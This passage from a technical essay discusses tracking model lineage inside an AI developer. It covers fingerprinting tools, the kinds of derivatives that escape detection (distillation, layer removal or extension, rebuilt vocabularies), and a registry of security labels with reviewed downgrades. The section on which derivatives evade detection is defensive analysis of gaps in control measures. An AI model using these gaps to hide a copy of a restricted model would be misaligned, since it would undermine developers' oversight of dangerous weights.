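Other tools are faster but give less certain results. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model and saves a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB. In its main test, it picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives and gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 3%. Cisco released a similar toolkit in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco reports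 four errors in 111 pairs and none on ordinary fine-tuned or quantized models.

These tools could also catch an incorrectly recorded merge. Bin Adil and Aamir used the fingerprints of three candidate parents to estimate each parent's share of one merged model. Their estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, while the maker's published recipe was 36%, 34% and 30%. The method needs a list of candidate parents, which the registry could supply. If an employee averaged P with Q and recorded only Q, the fingerprints would probably reveal P's share.

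### Which derivatives escape detection?

Changes to a model's structure make its parent hardest to identify. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a direct comparison of weights found almost no similarity between Llama 2 7B and versions with whole parts of their layers removed. Bin Adil and Aamir's program found no match for a model built by extending a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. It also returned no verdict on a copy in one common 4-bit format, though it ranked the true parent first. Cisco's four errors involved either severe shrinking, such as cutting 12 layers to four and halving their width, or a completely rebuilt vocabulary.

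Weight comparison does not detect distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored derivatives of small GPT-2 models on a scale where near-copies score close to 1 and unrelated models close to zero. Quantized copies and models with adapters scored at least 0.996, fine-tuned and pruned models at least 0.855, and distilled students about 0.002. The test would miss the link between P and its student and match the student to the public model it started from, so a reviewer who relied on the test might conclude that the student was Public.

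Comparing models' behaviour might reveal whether one was trained on another's outputs, but the evidence is weak. Chang and colleagues studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. They found each Nemotron model's 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour in a catalogue of 1,159 models. Qwen models made up 28.1% of the neighbours of the Nemotron models built on Qwen, compared with 14.9% of the catalogue. For Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, the figure was 20.4%. The excess over the catalogue's share might come from training on text generated by Qwen models, but Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out differences in the catalogue or chance. Differences this small can describe a family of models but can't establish the ancestry of a single checkpoint.

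P's developer can therefore raise a label because of a match, but should never lower one because no match was found. It should also investigate weaker matches than a public tool would report. Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold for reporting a match because they regard a false accusation as the worst error. Inside a company, a false match takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed one could leave a copy of P on an Internal server.

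### The request for a lower label

After the registry computes a default label, a team may ask a reviewer to lower it, such as by moving P's student from Restricted to Internal. As in the earlier example, the student's best test score was 30 and the threshold is 50.

| Part of the request | Entry for P's student |
|---|---|
| File | The student's checksum |
| Change | Remove the capabilities mark, so that the label falls from Restricted to Internal |
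| Evidence | A score of 30 plus 15.2 points of safety margin, which is below 50, with the test records |
| Related files | Anything made from P that has already received a lower label |
| Approvers | Two people from outside the team that made the student |
| Scope | Use by staff, including 4-bit copies but not versions with further training |
| Review date | Six months after approval, or sooner if testers find a better way to bring out the skill |

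The request depends on reviewers having already removed the student's other marks. The checksum ties the approval to the file the testers examined, and the list of related files helps reviewers notice releases that are unsafe together.

The scope determines which label the student's derivatives inherit. If it covered only the student's file, even a 4-bit copy would be Restricted again, but if it covered everything made from the student, a team could fine-tune the student on a dangerous skill and keep the Internal label.

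Unlike a government declassification date, the review date raises the label back to Restricted unless someone renews the approval. This suits approvals based on test results, which can become outdated. An approval based on a permanent fact doesn't need a review date. For example, the student will never contain P's weights, so that mark can stay off indefinitely.

### Raising a label later

A registry that stores only each file's current label can't easily undo a mistake. It should instead keep the inherited marks and the approved removals separately, and work out the label from them:

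current label = inherited marks − removals still in force

If an approval expires or a reviewer withdraws it, the mark returns to that file and to any descendants that relied on the approval. The same calculation works when someone adds a mark to a parent. But a new finding must also cancel any removal that it contradicts. Otherwise, if testers discovered that the student had the dangerous skill after all, the old approval would keep removing the capabilities mark.

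Raising many labels at once can disrupt work. For example, the servers running a customer-facing service might lose permission to load the model it depends on. Meta's tools let an engineer propose a label, simulate its effects on everything downstream and suspend enforcement for the flows that would break. Engineers then fix those flows one by one. P's developer could suspend enforcement in this way for a minor correction, but it should cut off access immediately if the finding is serious. It would also have to use the storage logs to trace copies that staff made while the label was lower.

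### One month of checkpoints

An example with invented numbers can show what difference reviewed downgrades make. Suppose P's developer writes 3,000 checkpoints in a month. Public figures are little help here because they describe what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, found that fine-tuned models made up 21% of downloads on Hugging Face and quantized models 4%.

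The example makes these assumptions:

- The company's training code is Internal, so no new checkpoint starts as Public.
- Nobody asks for a lower label on fine-tuned copies, quantized copies or averages, because they are too close to P.
- A standing rule lowers the label of any adapter stored without P if tests show that it doesn't remove refusals or teach a dangerous skill. Of the 500 adapters, 20 fail.
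- Another standing rule covers small research models if P only chose their public training text. In 20 of 400 cases the log shows that P also wrote some of the text, so those models stay Restricted.
- Testing a student is expensive, so teams make requests for only 40 of the 300 students, and 25 pass.

| Checkpoints | Number | Label under full inheritance | Label after reviewed downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
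| Fine-tuned copies of P | 1,200 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Quantized copies | 400 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Averages of P with other models | 100 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Adapters trained on internal documents | 300 | Restricted | 280 Internal, 20 Restricted |
| Adapters trained on customer transcripts | 200 | Restricted, Customer | Internal, Customer |
| Students of P | 300 | Restricted | 25 Internal, 275 Restricted |
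| Small models whose text P chose | 400 | Restricted | 380 Internal, 20 Restricted |
| Small models with no link to P | 100 | Internal | Internal |

The totals for each label are:

| Label | Full inheritance | Reviewed downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, Customer | 200 | 0 |
| Restricted | 2,700 | 2,015 |
| Internal, Customer | 0 | 200 |
| Internal | 100 | 785 |

Under full inheritance, 97% of the month's checkpoints are Restricted, with or without the compartment. Reviewed downgrades reduce that to 67%. The share stays above half because 1,700 of the files are fine-tuned copies, quantized copies or averages. If teams trained half of the fine-tuned copies as separate adapters instead, and all of those adapters qualified for the lower label, the share would fall to 47%.

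The standing rules save reviewers a great deal of time. Spending an hour on each of the 940 requests would occupy about six full-time staff. If software applied the two rules and people checked only 5% of those 900 cases, they would need 45 hours for the sample and 40 for the students, or about half of one person's month. Testing the students would take extra time. Reviewers would also see fewer routine requests, which should make a bad one easier to notice. But the two rules lower the labels of 860 files, so a mistake in either could expose hundreds of checkpoints at once. The registry should record which rule lowered each label, so that the developer can reverse all the changes made under a faulty rule together.

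Suppose that at the end of the month someone discovers private customer emails in P's training data, and P gains the Customer compartment. Under full inheritance, the compartment spreads to all of P's descendants, including 2,700 that didn't have it before. With reviewed downgrades, it spreads to 2,040. The 860 files under the standing rules are unaffected, because the separate adapters contain none of P's weights and the small models were not trained on P's text. The 25 students that had become Internal gain the compartment, because nobody had searched their training text for those emails. Users without clearance for customer data lose access to these students until a search of the training text finds none of the emails.
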